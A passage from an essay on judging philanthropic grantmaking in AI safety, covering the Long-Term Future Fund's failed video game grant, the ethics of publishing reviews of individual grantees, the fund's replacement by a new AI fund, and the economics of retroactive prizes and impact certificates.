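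The lighter approach makes sense for a single grant, but staff can excuse any number of failures if they consider each one separately. If a funder makes ten grants with a 50% chance each and all ten fail, no single failure is surprising, but the chance of all ten failing is only about one in a thousand. Staff would notice this only by looking at the results together. Open Philanthropy had a way to do this, because its staff scored their original predictions when they renewed a grant. Outsiders couldn't do the same, because the organisation planned to publish results mainly when they were especially informative, and those results don't show how the typical grant went.

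Open Philanthropy uses the check-ins to learn, but what grantees say in them is also central to whether it renews their funding. A grantee who wants another grant has a reason to describe a setback as bad luck.

Tolerance can be hard on grantees too if the funder never says what it wants. The former head of an AI policy advocacy group complained of not knowing how many bills, meetings or press citations its funders expected for about $2 million. With clear expectations, the group might have changed its work or turned down the money. The same person proposed that AI safety funders score applications against written criteria, as public funders of homelessness services do, and explain in writing whenever they override the score.

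That is a sensible way to find out what a funder values. But nobody knows a measure for research as good as the number of apartments a homelessness charity provides. If grantees earn points for papers or meetings, they will produce papers and meetings. The written explanation is probably the more valuable half of the proposal, because an evaluator can later compare it with what happened.

### The $100,000 video game

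In July 2022 the Long-Term Future Fund approved $100,000 for Lone Pine Games to develop and market a video game about the stop button problem, which is how to build an AI system that won't resist being switched off. Almost two years later, a critic could find no sign of the game. The company's only release was a city-building game from 2020, which it had since abandoned. The critic claimed to have found many similar cases, including independent researchers who had published no papers, and called for a thorough evaluation of past grants.

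The application's main evaluator agreed that the grant looked bad in retrospect and said the fund probably wouldn't make the same grant now. The evaluator added that most early projects of this kind produce nothing, and that money was unusually plentiful in 2022. Both points are reasonable, and one failed high-risk project is almost no evidence about a fund's judgement. The critic also chose this example, so it is as unrepresentative as a funder's favourite success.

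A better question is whether the developer had tried. One commenter suggested that if a grantee produces nothing and also didn't put in a reasonable amount of time, the funder should treat the money as misspent. A fund manager believed the developer had worked the agreed hours. The distinction between failing and not trying matters in Gross and Bergstrom's model because a funder that checks effort can forgive failure without rewarding people who do nothing.

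The fund asked grantees for a progress report every six months, but it had not tied payments for the game to milestones. The manager said working out suitable milestones could double the time it took to assess an application, and was also reluctant to demand money back unless both sides had agreed in advance what counted as satisfactory progress.

Even a finished game would have been hard to judge. Another game about AI risk, *Universal Paperclips*, attracted more than 450,000 players in 11 days. One participant in the discussion knew of nobody who had gone into AI safety because of it. But the grant's evaluator knew several people who had discovered ideas about AI safety through the game, and guessed that this alone was worth more than $100,000.

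The fund agreed that it should publish more retrospective evaluation. It said it had commissioned some, but was unhappy with the results and was looking for a better approach. The reviews may have been too poor to be worth publishing, but the fund didn't say what was wrong with them. A funder that can shelve the reviews it dislikes will tend to publish flattering ones, even if it is trying to be fair. The fund could prevent this by agreeing with the reviewer beforehand to publish the review whatever it concludes, with a reply from the fund if it disagrees.

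### Publishing verdicts on individuals

Many of the fund's grants went to individuals, so publicly reviewing its decisions also meant publicly reviewing those people. In *2018-2019 Long-Term Future Fund Grantees*, Sempere worried that researchers who had produced nothing might already feel bad, and that a negative verdict could lead others to treat them poorly. Most had probably taken sensible risks. The verdicts were also speculative, and a mistake would hurt the person more than it would help readers. Sempere shared the full version with some of the fund's managers, several of whom found it at least somewhat useful.

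Another argument for privacy is that if a failed project can damage someone's reputation for years, people will apply with safer projects or not apply at all. But Sempere acknowledged that publishing might help the wider community understand the fund's decisions.

Sempere asked permission for one of the two published examples, a $50,000 grant for a community centre in Moscow, and another grantee volunteered in the online discussion. Asking permission seems like a natural compromise, although people whose projects went well are more likely to agree. If half of all grants succeed, and half of the successful grantees but only a tenth of the others give permission, 83% of the published verdicts will be positive.

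A funder can publish the size, type and result of every grant without names, though people in a small field may recognise some of them. A second evaluator could check the verdicts by rating a random sample of the grants under a confidentiality agreement, and the funder could publish how often the two evaluators agreed. The funder should tell applicants about the evaluation, the checks and what will be published before they apply. Sempere didn't evaluate grants where the relevant information came from people who had shared it without expecting an evaluation.

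### What a track record belongs to

The Long-Term Future Fund closed in 2026, having made more than 820 grants worth just under $35 million since 2017. EA Funds, which ran it, replaced it with the Transformative AI Fund, which has a new full-time team under Lowe Lundin. In *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund*, the outgoing head explained that the new team didn't keep the old name because the fund's track record was "mostly a reflection of particular people's judgement", and keeping the name would have given the team a reputation it had not earned.

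Funders are rarely this candid, and the fund's history supports the statement. Its first rounds, under Nick Beckstead, went mostly to established organisations, while the team that followed made more speculative grants. Donors who looked up the fund's record were therefore already seeing the combined work of at least two different groups.

The managers are only part of the explanation. The outgoing head also described avoiding some kinds of grant because they created legal work or reputational risk for the organisation that housed the fund. The state of the funding market mattered too, as the video game grant shows. The same managers, using the same judgement, may get different results somewhere with different rules, more money and different applicants.

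The old fund also relied on people who spent most of their time on other work, such as research or running organisations, in the belief that this gave them better judgement about what to fund. The new fund has full-time grantmakers, so its results will differ from the old fund's for several reasons at once, and comparing the two won't show which arrangement is better.

If a track record is attributable to individual managers, donors need to know who made each decision. Even then, if eight managers had shared the 820 grants equally, each would have about 100, far too few to distinguish a 5% hit rate from a 10% one. Records of what each manager predicted and argued would be more informative, because they would show how often a manager's disagreements with colleagues turned out to be justified.

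Most of the fund's remaining money, about $2.8 million, is due to go to existing applicants and other projects that the old managers choose, partly through a new platform called Lightcone Commons, where evaluators rank projects and each funder decides how much weight to give each evaluator. This could make individual track records much more useful, provided the platform keeps the rankings and someone checks them later. It could also concentrate money on the people who were luckiest in their first few years.

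The Transformative AI Fund started with about $0.9 million. EA Funds plans to publish a report every quarter, including examples of grants and the reasons for them, and asks donors to judge the fund by those reports. Grants that need privacy will appear only in the totals. Quarterly reports can show how quickly the fund answers applicants and whether its reasoning makes sense. They will reveal little about hits for several years, and EA Funds expects most grants to return little or nothing.

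Starting afresh is fair to the new team, but a fund that changes its name whenever its managers leave never builds up a long record, good or bad. The old grants and their results should stay public, and the former managers should take that record with them to their next funds.

### Paying for results afterwards

A funder can avoid predicting which projects will succeed by promising to pay for successes after they happen. The simplest version is a retroactive prize. A more elaborate version uses impact certificates, which are tradable claims on the credit for a project. The researcher sells part of the certificate to investors to cover her costs. If the project succeeds, the funder buys the certificate from whoever owns it.

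Suppose a project costs $50,000 and has a 10% chance of a result for which the funder will pay $1 million. The certificate is worth $100,000 on average, so the researcher can sell half of it for $50,000 and do the work. An investor who owns many such certificates can afford nine failures for every success. The researcher keeps the other half, so she still has a reason to work hard. In principle, this deals with the problem in Gross and Bergstrom's model, because investors carry most of the risk that makes scientists cautious.

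Prizes are also expensive. On average, the funder pays $100,000 for work that a grant would have bought for $50,000. The extra expense is worthwhile only if investors find good projects the funder would have missed, or if the prospect of a prize makes people do better work.

Investors will also want compensation for waiting. If they require a return of 10% a year and the result takes nine years, an average payment of $100,000 is worth about $42,000 today, which no longer covers the cost. If they think there is an even chance that the funder will have closed or changed its priorities by then, the figure falls to $21,000. Retroactive funding therefore suits work whose value becomes clear quickly, and slow research may still need grants.

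The pilots so far have been small. In 2021 Optimism, which develops software for the Ethereum blockchain, distributed $1 million among 58 projects that had already helped its users. In 2023 the blogger Scott Alexander and the funding platform Manifund tried the version with investors, making $20,000 available for forecasting projects. Optimism's round showed that a panel can agree on how to divide a prize fund. But Optimism had proposed the idea only months earlier, so most of the winners can't have done their work in the hope of winning.

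Prizes can also steer people towards whatever the judges find easy to measure. After Sempere's review, the director of EA Funds floated the idea of paying $2,000 for any evaluation of its grants that received more than 120 points from forum readers, whatever it concluded. The director wanted to avoid paying evaluators to say what the fund wanted to hear, but admitted that they could game the score. The prize would give them a reason to write something readers enjoyed, such as an attack on an absurd-sounding grant.

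The most serious risk is that investors share in a project's successes but not in the harm it does. Suppose a project costs $50,000 and has a 10% chance of doing $1 million worth of good, a 10% chance of doing $3 million worth of harm, and otherwise does nothing. On average it does $200,000 worth of harm, so nobody should fund it. But a certificate for the project can't be worth less than zero, so it is worth $100,000 on average, and investors will pay the $50,000. A market also makes it easier for a reckless project to find support, because it needs only one investor who is careless or too optimistic.

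The funder could have someone review a project's risks before investors can buy in, and make the project ineligible for any later payment if it fails the review. This would be safer than announcing that it will pay only for projects that were a good idea at the time, however well they turned out. Under that rule, judges would have to estimate the harm a project could have done after seeing it succeed, and people are bad at ignoring outcomes even when they want to.
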